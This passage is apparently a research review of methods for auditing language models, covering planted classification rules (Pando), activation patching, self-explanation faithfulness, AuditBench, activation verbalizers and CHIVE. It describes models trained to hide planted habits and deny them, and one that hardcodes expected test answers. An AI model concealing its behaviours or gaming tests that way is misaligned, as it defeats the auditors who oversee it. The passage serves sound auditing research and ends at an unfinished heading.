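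The last row of the table needs a different explanation, since features ranked by gradient barely reflect any of the three factors. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features don't break the gradient down well. The problem could also be the features' labels, which hardly ever mentioned a car field. The analysis ignores any feature whose label doesn't mention one, even if the feature carries the right information. Under either explanation, these features barely help an investigator who can only read the labels, but the analysis doesn't show that the features themselves lack the information.

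### An automated search for something better

To find out whether a better investigator could be built, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, work on one for about 25 hours, at a cost of about $600. Claude Code started with an investigator that combined ordinary gradients and the model's own explanation. It could add or combine tools and change the prompts, but not the inputs. It tried 78 variants, developing them only on car models without explanations.

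The final version used RelP, generated simple candidate rules from the highest-scoring fields, and told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against all ten examples. It was 82.7 percent accurate on car models, compared with 80.7 percent for RelP alone. It was 1.4 points ahead in the other two scenarios and 0.8 points ahead on models with false explanations. These gains are mostly within the margin of error, though field F1 rose by 2 to 5 points. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other ideas, including SAE features, attention weights and the logit lens. Some of its early judgements were unreliable because the same code could score 83.5 percent in one quick test and 77.3 percent in the next, so it switched to testing on 40 models at a time.

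The final investigator used explanations and attribution together, but the two weren't independent. If one field's RelP score was more than 1.5 times the next highest, the program put that field into the beginning of the model's reply. One model, whose rule depended on fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg), replied "no, because the mpg is 35". The program had supplied "mpg" because of the attribution scores and the model only had to complete the sentence, so this correct-looking self-report doesn't independently confirm those scores. On an input to another model, where no field met the threshold, the reply was "no, because it is not a 2015 black".

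That second model also shows that an investigator can fail to use good evidence. The model's rule used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, which had the three highest average RelP scores. But GPT-5.1, instructed to start with a simple rule, concluded that the answer was yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. Its proposed rule left out horsepower and had a held-out accuracy of 75 percent.

None of the 18 methods in *Pando*'s main study is a trained probe, so the paper doesn't show how probes compare with the other sources. The method called "logreg" is a logistic regression, but Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the field values of the ten labelled inputs, not to activations. Linear probes appear only among the ideas that Claude Code discarded. A researcher could test probes on *Pando*'s models by training one on some of them to predict which fields the rule uses, then trying it on models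 with other rules. The probe might transfer because all the models started from the same weights, though earlier results on probes and further training give reason for doubt.

### Rules of equal depth but unequal difficulty

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reused 80 of the car models. A model organism is a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Wang and colleagues found that a tree's depth is a poor guide to how complicated its rule is. In one depth-3 tree, the randomly assigned answers made two of the three fields irrelevant, so the tree reduced to "yes if the car is used". All nine methods they tested recovered this rule perfectly. Another depth-3 tree depended on brand, number of seats and price, and average accuracy was 63 percent.

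The way Zhong and colleagues built the trees makes such cases common. A depth-2 tree has four paths, each taken by about a quarter of the inputs. For the yes answers to make up between 40 and 60 percent, exactly two of the four paths must end in yes, which leaves six arrangements:

- In two of them, both yes answers are on the same side of the first test, so the second test makes no difference.
- In two others, the yes answers are on the same side of the second test in both branches. The first field then drops out if the branches use the same cut-off.
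- In the remaining two, the answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, and neither field predicts it alone.

A simple rule like "used and under $50,000" can hardly occur at depth 2, because only about a quarter of inputs would satisfy it. The average for depth 2 therefore combines rules nearly as easy as those at depth 1 with rules for which no single field is useful on its own.

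Wang and colleagues measured this effective complexity by finding the one-field rule that best reproduced the planted rule's answers on the 100 test descriptions. The more accurate this one-field rule was, the simpler the planted rule.

| Depth | Average accuracy of the best one-field rule | Rules that one field reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
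| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

Differences in rule complexity can make it look as if rules are easier to recover from models that have kept more of their general abilities. Simpler rules are easier to recover, and they also do less damage to a model's other abilities during fine-tuning. Across the 80 models, scores on a general-knowledge test and a test of chat quality had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 with the accuracy of every investigator that used a language model. This was true even of the investigator that saw only the ten labels, whose accuracy couldn't depend on chat quality because it never chatted with the model. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the best one-field rule, the correlations fell to nearly zero.

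The ranking of tools in *Pando* holds despite this objection because every tool worked on the same models. The objection applies more to comparisons between the three groups of models. For instance, an investigator that saw only labels, and never an explanation, was 73.0 percent accurate on models with true explanations and 75.0 percent on the others. The rules in the first group may have been slightly harder, or the difference may be chance. A rule's complexity also affected accuracy less with attribution than with most other evidence. The correlation between a rule's simplicity and the investigator's accuracy was 0.59 with RelP and 0.76 with labels alone, which fits the finding that RelP helps most when one field isn't enough.

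A single run on one model is weak evidence because results vary widely between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP investigator five times on a model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Its accuracy was 76, 87, 47, 57 and 77 percent, and it never found the full rule. Three of its rules relied on interior and price, and one relied only on fuel economy. Averaging over 240 models removes most of this variation, but anyone studying a single model should run the investigator several times.

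### Damage from the training, and other limits

Wang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning also lowered the models' chat quality, with the 80 models scoring on average only 86 percent as high as the original Gemma. They then taught the same rules to new copies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The new models met the same 95 percent standard for applying the rule and kept more of their other abilities.

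The logit lens tended to gain accuracy in the models whose abilities had recovered most. Changes in four measures of a model's condition accounted for 25 percent of the variation in how much the logit lens results changed. The comparison is between two models with the same rule, so the rule's complexity can't explain the pattern. But the pattern is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat labels alone on undamaged models. Explanations showed no comparable pattern, even though a damaged model may output nothing after "because".

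In their recap, Zhong and colleagues advise readers to trust the negative results more than the positive ones. Conditions in *Pando* favoured attribution, since each relevant field corresponds to a few specific words in the description. In a real audit, the model might decide by the tone of a request or by something the text only implies, so there may be no particular token to highlight. A tool that fails under conditions this simple will probably fail under harder ones.

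The negative results also have limits. The researchers used SAEs and circuit-tracing tools that others had trained on Gemma before it learned the rules, partly to save money and partly because retraining them on car descriptions might have leaked more labelled examples. These tools may therefore lack a good feature for a concept that fine-tuning created or strengthened. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original Gemma did not clearly improve the results. The results also come from one small base model, and larger models may be better at explaining their decisions and harder to interpret with attribution.

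The investigators could not choose their inputs, although choosing them is the most direct way to settle a disagreement between two candidate rules. Zhong and colleagues name this as a next step. With ten queries, an investigator could submit one description and nine copies, each with a single field changed. If a copy received a different label from the original, the changed field would matter for that description, and the investigator would have learned this without looking inside the model.

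## Whether the stated rule and the classification share one internal cause

In the *Pando* models with false explanations, the labels and the stated reasons came from separate decision trees. A model's labels and stated reasons can also have separate internal causes when its statements are correct.

High consistency between a model's labels and its stated rule, such as Loo and colleagues found for GPT-4, doesn't show that the two have a common internal cause. Suppose two copies of a model read the same labelled strings, then one labels a hundred new strings and the other writes down the rule. If both infer "contains 'lizard'", the written rule predicts every label, yet nothing in the second copy affected the labels. A single model may also produce its labels and its statement through separate processes.

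Whether the stated rule and the classification share one cause matters if an investigator wants to rely on the statement for unusual strings or after further training. If the model infers the two separately, they may disagree in those cases. If a single representation produces both, a change in the rule the model applies should also change the rule it states. An investigator who only wants to predict labels for strings like those she has tested can ignore the question.

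### Four ways to reach agreement

*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* sets out several candidate explanations as causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It dates from April 2025, and Brown University's *Undergraduate Honors Theses* page names Daniel Kang as its author. Four of the possible graphs are especially relevant:

- One representation lies behind both. The model forms a representation of the rule from the examples, and this representation produces the label and the statement.
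- The model makes two separate inferences from the examples, one for the label and one for the statement.
- The model makes up a statement to fit the label. It writes "True" and then looks for a rule that would justify this answer.
- The model makes the label fit the statement. It writes a rule and then follows its own text.

A model can also combine these graphs. The order of the questions excludes one of them, because an answer can't depend on text the model hasn't written yet. Kang asked for the label first, which excludes the fourth graph, where the stated rule influences the label. Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule first, which excludes the third, where the label influences the stated rule.

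*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that factors outside the prompt, such as a model's general tendencies, can shape both the decision and the explanation. Its test edits the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions the edit when the edit changes the decision. This can expose a false explanation, but it measures influence only from outside the model. A model that makes two good inferences, one for the decision and one for the explanation, would pass as easily as a model that uses a single representation for both.

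### Activation patching

To tell the graphs apart, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see which outputs follow. Activation patching, whose results RelP estimates, is one way to do this. For the lizard task, it could work like this:

1. The researcher writes two prompts that end with the same new string, "gate lizard clay rain shoe". The examples in the base prompt follow "contains 'lizard'", so the model answers True. Those in the donor prompt follow "starts with 'lizard'", so it answers False.
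2. She runs the donor prompt and stores its activations.
3. She runs the base prompt again, but at one layer and one token she replaces the activation with the donor's. The model then finishes its computation as usual.
4. She records the label and asks for the rule.
5. She repeats this for other layers and tokens, to find out where a patch has an effect.

A patch can shift the label's logits without changing the label. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models carry out conditional rules given in the prompt, therefore also measures recovery. If LD is the difference between the two labels' logits, here z(T) − z(F),

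recovery = (LD patched − LD base) ÷ (LD donor − LD base)

If the difference is 4 in the base run, −4 in the donor run and −2 after the patch, recovery is 0.75 and the label has changed to False. The paper counts a changed label only if the two possible labels together still have at least 30 percent of the probability. Otherwise, a patch that only disrupted the model's output could be mistaken for one that changed its judgment about the rule.

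Patching doesn't require decoding the activation first. This is an advantage because Nadaf could sometimes steer a model where his decoders found nothing.

The table shows what each graph predicts for a patch and for two simpler interventions on the text.

| Causal graph | Patch a rule representation before either answer | Swap the written label, then ask for the rule | Swap the written rule, then ask for a label |
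|---|---|---|---|
| One representation behind both | Label and statement change | Statement stays | Label stays |
| Two separate inferences | Only one of them changes | Statement stays | Label stays |
| Statement made to fit the label | Both change, the statement because of the label | Statement changes | Label stays |
| Label made to fit the statement | Both change, the label because of the statement | Statement stays | Label changes |

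If both outputs change, the researcher can repeat the patch but put the original label back into the text before asking for the rule. The statement should still change under the first graph but not under the third. The string must also be a discriminating input, because otherwise only a change in the statement could show that the patch had worked.

A patch that changes the label but not the stated rule is harder to interpret. The label and the statement may have separate causes, or the patch may have changed something computed after the rule, such as whether this particular string satisfies it. In the second case, the statement would stay the same even if it and the label both depended on one representation of the rule.

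### The Brown University experiments

Kang tried these interventions on a small Llama 3.1 model, using objects such as "small blue triangle" and the kind of rule that Loo and colleagues gave GPT-4. (The thesis calls the model "Llama 3.1 7b", presumably meaning the 8-billion-weight version.) The results are preliminary. A second set of experiments, on whether the model builds "either but not both" out of simpler operations, has no results yet.

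In the patching experiment, Kang disturbed the input vectors of the label words until the model reversed its answer for the test object, then copied activations between the disturbed run and the normal one. (The text and the figure captions give opposite directions for the copying.) For the rule "not a circle", the patches that changed the label were in early layers, at the words describing the test object. For "blue or a circle", they were more scattered. The stated rule never changed along with the label in either case, and Kang concludes that the model probably has two representations of the rule.

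The other two experiments changed the text:

- For five rules with ten sets of 15 examples each, Kang ran every set with two different test objects that should get the same label. The stated rule changed meaningfully about 80 percent of the time, although the prompt gave no label for the test object.
- Kang let the model label an object, swapped the label in the text, and then asked for the rule. The stated rule changed about 90 percent of the time on average.

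Kang infers a mixed graph from all three experiments. In this graph, the examples and the test object shape one representation, which produces the label. The label then influences a second representation, which produces the statement.

The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the patches may have missed the rule. The patches that worked for "not a circle" were at the words for the test object, where the activations may reflect only whether that object fits the rule. Kang also patched mainly after the examples. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) studied prompts whose examples taught a model to classify sentiment or question types, and found that the rule contributed directly to the decision mostly at the label positions. If Kang's model stored a shared representation at the examples' labels, patches after the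 examples could have missed it.

The 90 percent figure also has an explanation that doesn't require the model to invent rules to justify its labels. Suppose the rule is "not a circle" and the model correctly labels a blue triangle True. Once Kang changes this to False, the prompt in effect contains a sixteenth example that contradicts the rule. Any good learner would look for a different rule, even if it used a single representation both to classify and to state the rule. The result shows only that the label affects the rule the model states.

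The 80 percent figure has no baseline. Kang doesn't report how often the stated rule changed when the same prompt ran twice, or how often the model gave the two test objects different labels, so part of the effect may come from random variation or from differences in the labels.

The experiments also conflict with each other. Swapping the label changed the model's stated rule 90 percent of the time. Because the model wrote its label before its rule, reversing the label with a patch should usually have changed the rule too, but it never did. Kang ran the patching only once for each of the two rules, which is too little to find out why.

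Kang's use of a small model for the patching adds to the doubt. In preliminary tests, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B stated rules better than GPT-4 had. The small models labelled objects well when that was their only task, but did badly when they also had to state the rule. Kang suggests that the small model used for the patching can't retain a rule for long. Kang predicts that in large models the label and the rule will usually change together, but has no results to test this.

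A new test could start with parts of a network already linked to a rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traced a model's answers on the abstract pattern ABA to a three-stage circuit. The circuit was identifiable after a single example, when accuracy was only 17 percent. A researcher could patch that circuit and ask the model both to continue the pattern and to name it.

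### When training links explanations to behaviour

Kang counted complete changes in the label and the rule. A researcher can also compare how strongly patches at different places affect each output. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) bases a score called Causal Faithfulness on this idea. It uses patching to attribute a model's answer and its explanation to internal causes, and measures how consistent the two attributions are.

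*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar comparison to models trained to explain themselves. The main model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A". It then reported, using fixed wording, whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Before training on explanations, the model's reports were right only 14 to 18 percent of the time across three tasks.

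The model was trained on correct reports about its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its answers. Its answers still changed somewhat, so some of the training reports were no longer accurate. On new questions, its reports matched its current behaviour about 88 percent of the time and its original behaviour 78.5 percent of the time. Where the two behaviours differed, the reports matched the current one in 79 percent of cases. That share was 82 percent for moral judgements of personal stories and 63 percent for refusals of requests.

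Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. Without the penalty, the model's answers changed much more during training, and the coupling disappeared. A separate copy trained to report on the changed model was right only 78.5 percent of the time, so the coupling wasn't a side effect of the new behaviour being easier to predict.

The patching experiment used pairs of questions that shared the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. It copied activations between the two questions at many layers and tokens, and measured recovery of the answer and of the report in separate runs. The table shows how closely the two effects varied together across patching positions.

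| Model | Correlation between effects on answer and report |
|---|---|
| Before training on explanations | 0.20 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.53 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.89 |

The question about the hint doesn't include the model's answer, so the model can't fit its report to a label in the text. The correlation of 0.89 therefore favours a shared cause over two separate inferences. It doesn't prove one, because it shows only that the same places matter for both outputs, and those places might hold different information for each.

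A second comparison gave a less clear result. The report describes what the model would answer without the hint, so Guo and colleagues also measured how patches affected that answer. The effects on the report and on that answer were correlated when they copied activations from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer wouldn't, but not in the other direction. They call this test noisier and can't explain the asymmetry.

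Another of their experiments resembles planting a behaviour by fine-tuning. They trained the model to answer invented questions, such as how to classify a "sorvian crystal specimen", but to explain only its answers to real ones. Its explanations were right for 90.5 percent of the invented questions it had learned and 79.8 percent of new invented ones. A model trained only on the real questions predicted these results no better than chance.

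This result looks very different from that of the fine-tuned GPT-3, which stated none of its planted rules correctly, but the tasks aren't equivalent. A model can report that its answer would change to B just by working out its answer without the hint, so it doesn't need to represent a general rule, let alone put one into words. Guo and colleagues show that training can connect a model's answers with its reports about single answers, but the connection may not extend to a rule covering every input.

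The connection also depends on how the model is trained. With LoRA, it appeared at ranks of 96 or more but not at 80 or below. It remained when all the training reports came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53 percent of questions, although accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. Four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also described their current behaviour better than their original behaviour, but the patching results are for Qwen3-8B.

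### Tying a recovered rule to activations

An investigator can also start from a rule that she has recovered herself and look for its causes inside the model. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, automate this with a method called MechaRule. On arithmetic problems, it works in three stages:

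1. A language model compares problems that the model under study got right and wrong, and proposes properties that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". A program combines these into rules that predict success.
2. MechaRule replaces single numbers in the activations with their average values and records which answers change. To save time, it first replaces whole groups, and divides a group further only if the group might contain a number with a large effect.
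3. For each influential number, it learns another rule that predicts which answers the replacement will change.

Qwen2-7B solved 71.8 percent of the problems, and MechaRule found 135 influential numbers in the model. Every correct answer became wrong when at least one of these numbers was replaced, and 72.8 percent of the wrong answers became correct. For 114 of the 135, the rule from the third stage predicted the changes on held-out problems with a correlation of at least 0.70. Only 41 reached that correlation on the full set, so the held-out count may be too favourable.

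Sovrano and colleagues also tested how much the initial rules helped. Across three models and two tasks, their method found 399 influential numbers, each with a rule that worked well on held-out data. That fell to 124 when they learned the initial rules from shuffled outcomes, and to 342 when they used no initial rules and grouped the inputs by the similarity of their activations instead. True initial rules were therefore clearly a better guide to the model's internals than false ones, but only a little better than no rules.

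None of these rules came from the model's own statements, and they describe when the model succeeds, not how it chooses a label. An experimenter could adapt the method by starting from a rule the model states, such as "starts with 'lizard'", and comparing the results with those for "contains 'lizard'". She could then replace the most influential activations and ask the model for its rule again.

If removing an activation makes both the labels and the stated rule wrong, the two may still have separate causes. Sovrano and colleagues point out that removing an activation can show that a behaviour needs it, but not that it is sufficient. The model may need the activation simply to read the string, in which case losing it would damage every answer. Patching in the activation from a donor prompt whose rule is "starts with 'lizard'" allows a more specific prediction. If one representation produces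 both outputs, the model should start to label strings by that rule and also state it as its own.

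## Whether the findings hold for hidden and natural behaviours

In *Pando*, GPT-5.1 was told that every label was a yes or no about a description with ten named fields. An auditor of a real model may not know which behaviour to look for, and the model may deny having it. AuditBench tests investigators on models trained to hide a planted behaviour. CHIVE, the procedure from *Would this change your answer?*, tests them on odd behaviours that nobody planted.

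### Habits that a model won't admit

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 habits. Some habits, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another becomes sceptical when a conversation reaches specific laws on AI. Like a classification rule, a triggered habit has a condition and an outcome, but the outcome is a tendency in free text.

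Sheshadri and colleagues planted each habit in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the habit. When the researchers tried to get the models to reveal their habits, the document-trained models did so on about 51 percent of prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9 percent. The researchers call the 9 percent a surprising demonstration of introspection, since these models had learned from examples of the habit rather than descriptions of it.

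They then trained all the models not to admit their habits, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one. After the stronger training, the two rates were about 2 and 1 percent.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the habit. This standard is more lenient than held-out accuracy, because nine guesses can be wrong and the correct one doesn't have to predict when the habit appears.

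| Tool besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Auxiliary model has the target continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Auxiliary model has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Auxiliary model supplies the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without an auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
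| Shifting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, an auxiliary language model wrote many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. The techniques did not help when Haiku had to apply them itself, partly because it seldom used them. Haiku never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The prompts worked because a habit can show in a model's output even when the model doesn't report it. When prompted to write user messages, the model that favours Anthropic researchers made up users who worked at Anthropic. Haiku then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this habit.

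Elsewhere, the effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the models were trained. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the milder training against admission, but changed it by about one point on the matching demonstration-trained models. After the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for demonstration-trained ones.

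The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and one kind of steering. SAE features and the logit lens generally added little for any type of model. One exception was a document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, for which SAE features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the auxiliary-model tools raised it to 15.

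### How this compares with planted decision trees

SAE features and the logit lens did poorly in *Pando* as well, so that finding seems to carry over to larger models and vaguer rules. AuditBench didn't test whether attribution's success also carries over, because its tools included neither RelP nor gradient saliency. Its finding that black-box tools beat white-box ones therefore doesn't contradict RelP's lead in *Pando*.

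Unlike the methods in *Pando*, AuditBench's tools didn't all work from the same inputs. The black-box tools could generate new prompts, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. If none of those 50 mentions Anthropic, the activations may show no sign of the favouritism. This freedom to choose inputs probably explains part of the black-box tools' lead.

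The best black-box tool, which had the target continue plain text, worked much better on document-trained models than on demonstration-trained ones. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall average of 58.0 percent implies only about 31 percent on the demonstration-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own habit will easily write more of them, whereas a model that learned a rule from labelled strings has no such documents to imitate. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger training against admitting their habits, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

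As in *Pando*, some failures came after the tool had returned useful information. One model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE tool returned a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

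White-box tools may have helped with some of these models because fine-tuning on a single subject leaves marks that ordinary training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and computed

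δ_j = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original) at token j

for each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect δ_j to be meaningless.

To read δ_j, they inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model then assigned high probability. Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced "culinary". They also added a multiple of δ_j to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests, and the answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data.

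GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 82 percent of the models from this evidence alone, and for 91 percent when it could also ask the models five questions. Without the evidence, it did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. It got the details right less often. Its answers scored at least 4 on a 5-point scale for 30 percent of the models with the evidence and five questions, and for 1 percent without the evidence.

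Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a constant shift towards baking improves the model's predictions on all of them. When they removed the shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2, but some models also learned the planted facts less well. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

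Planted behaviours can therefore make internal methods look better than they would on a normally trained model. The AuditBench results fit this explanation, since white-box tools hardly helped with the demonstration-trained models, and half of the conversations used to train those models were ordinary. But those models also differ from the document-trained ones in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not be the reason.

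The fine-tuning in *Pando* was also very narrow. A trace of it that points to cars wouldn't help anyone find the rule, because every car model would have that trace and the investigator already knows the subject. RelP had to distinguish fields within that subject. Its scores might still be clearer than for a naturally trained classifier, because the training rewarded the model for little except attending to the right fields.

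### Putting activations into words

A linear probe tests for one property that the investigator chose in advance. *Activation verbalization* trains a second language model to take activations as input and describe them in words, so she can ask any question about them. The description reads like a statement from the first model, but it is derived from that model's activations, as a probe's output is. In the lizard case, she could supply the activation at the end of a string and ask which word matters for the label.

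In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such question-answering models on a variety of tasks. They report that the models matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. But this kind of training requires activations for which the researchers already know the right answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same structure as an SAE, with text in place of the list of features. One language model, V, turns an activation h into a description, and another, R, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

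loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality with R², the share of the variation that the reconstructions account for. They first trained both models on summaries of text, which gave an R² of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The NLA's descriptions can suggest what causes a behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. *Would this change your answer?* questions how much the NLA contributed, since the cause might have been easy to guess without it. Two older Claude models were given only a description of the behaviour.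 One had the right cause among its first three guesses in 10 of 10 samples, and the other in 6 of 10.

The descriptions also contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than specific ones, as were statements that recurred at several tokens, so they read the descriptions for recurring themes. They checked statements about the input, which a reader can verify. The same pattern may not hold for statements about what the model is computing.

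### Reading the activations or reading the text

A description that only repeats the text the model was reading can be accurate but adds nothing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two earlier methods have this problem. One, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), trains the second model to answer questions, much like an activation oracle. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency.

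With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT answered 64 percent of the questions correctly. The same Llama model also scored 64 percent when given the original text and the question but no activations. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction, the average was again 64 percent. Success on these questions therefore shows that the activations preserve the text, which the investigator already has.

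To test whether the methods could reveal something the text doesn't contain, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. The verbalizing model hadn't learned these facts, so it could get them only from the activations. When the names and attributes were made up, both methods scored zero on all six types of question. In another version, the researchers used realistic names but shuffled the attributes so that they no longer matched what one would expect from the name. The answers agreed better with the unshuffled attributes, so the verbalizing model was relying on its own associations.

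They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizing model but not to the target. LIT still gave answers matching those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of these matches, but probably not for the highest scores.

Li and colleagues didn't test activation oracles or NLAs, and their models had only 8 billion weights. There is some evidence that NLA descriptions are more closely connected to behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Odd answers became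 much more common. The description therefore captured something that affects the output, but the reward was also mentioned in the prompt.

A stricter test for a planted rule would use two models fine-tuned on different rules, such as "contains 'lizard'" and "ends with a digit". An investigator could give both models the same string and compare the descriptions of their activations. If both descriptions mentioned lizards, she would learn only about the string, not about either model's rule.

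### Behaviours that nobody planted

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) does without planted behaviours, and takes its answer key from experiments on the prompt:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours and writes a yes-or-no question that detects each one in a response.
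3. Opus then edits the prompt in different ways, collects 30 new responses for each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

One case concerned Google's Gemma-3-27B and a short program with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma described the call `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after Opus renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, so the original names must have caused the mistakes.

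In the test, a predictor model judges whether an edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The no cases aren't obvious, because Opus had selected each of these edits as promising enough to try. The predictor is given the original conversation and can use one tool up to five times to read the target's activations. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma, with three predictors.

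| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE features clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target. Changing the number of tool calls didn't help, nor did an overnight automated search for better instructions.

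The researchers examined the NLA's output to find out why. For 479 edits that changed the behaviour, a judge model looked for an explicit statement that the edited feature caused it, and found one in only three cases. Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30 percent of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation. The NLA mostly made Opus 4.8 more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the others.

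In one misleading case, Gemma had to fill in the name of a channel on Twitch, a streaming site, and wrote "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't affect Gemma's answer. Without the NLA, the predictor had correctly identified that setting as the only place the name appeared.

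The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. *Would this change your answer?* attributes the difference to where the cause of the behaviour lies. A planted secret can show up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, and an investigator can look for such anomalies. In CHIVE's natural cases, the cause is a feature of the prompt, and the investigator needs to find the link between that feature and the behaviour. A rule taught through examples in the prompt resembles these cases in this respect.

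CHIVE didn't test gradient attribution, the only white-box method that consistently helped in *Pando*, and it excluded steering and patching because they would come close to running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are fairly simple mistakes or odd choices. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Anthropic uses white-box tools for more complex questions, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something. The researchers still consider the tools useful for those questions, but recommend treating any causal claim from their output as only suggestive. For the behaviours in CHIVE, an investigator doesn't need to predict, since she can edit the prompt and run the model again.

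### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

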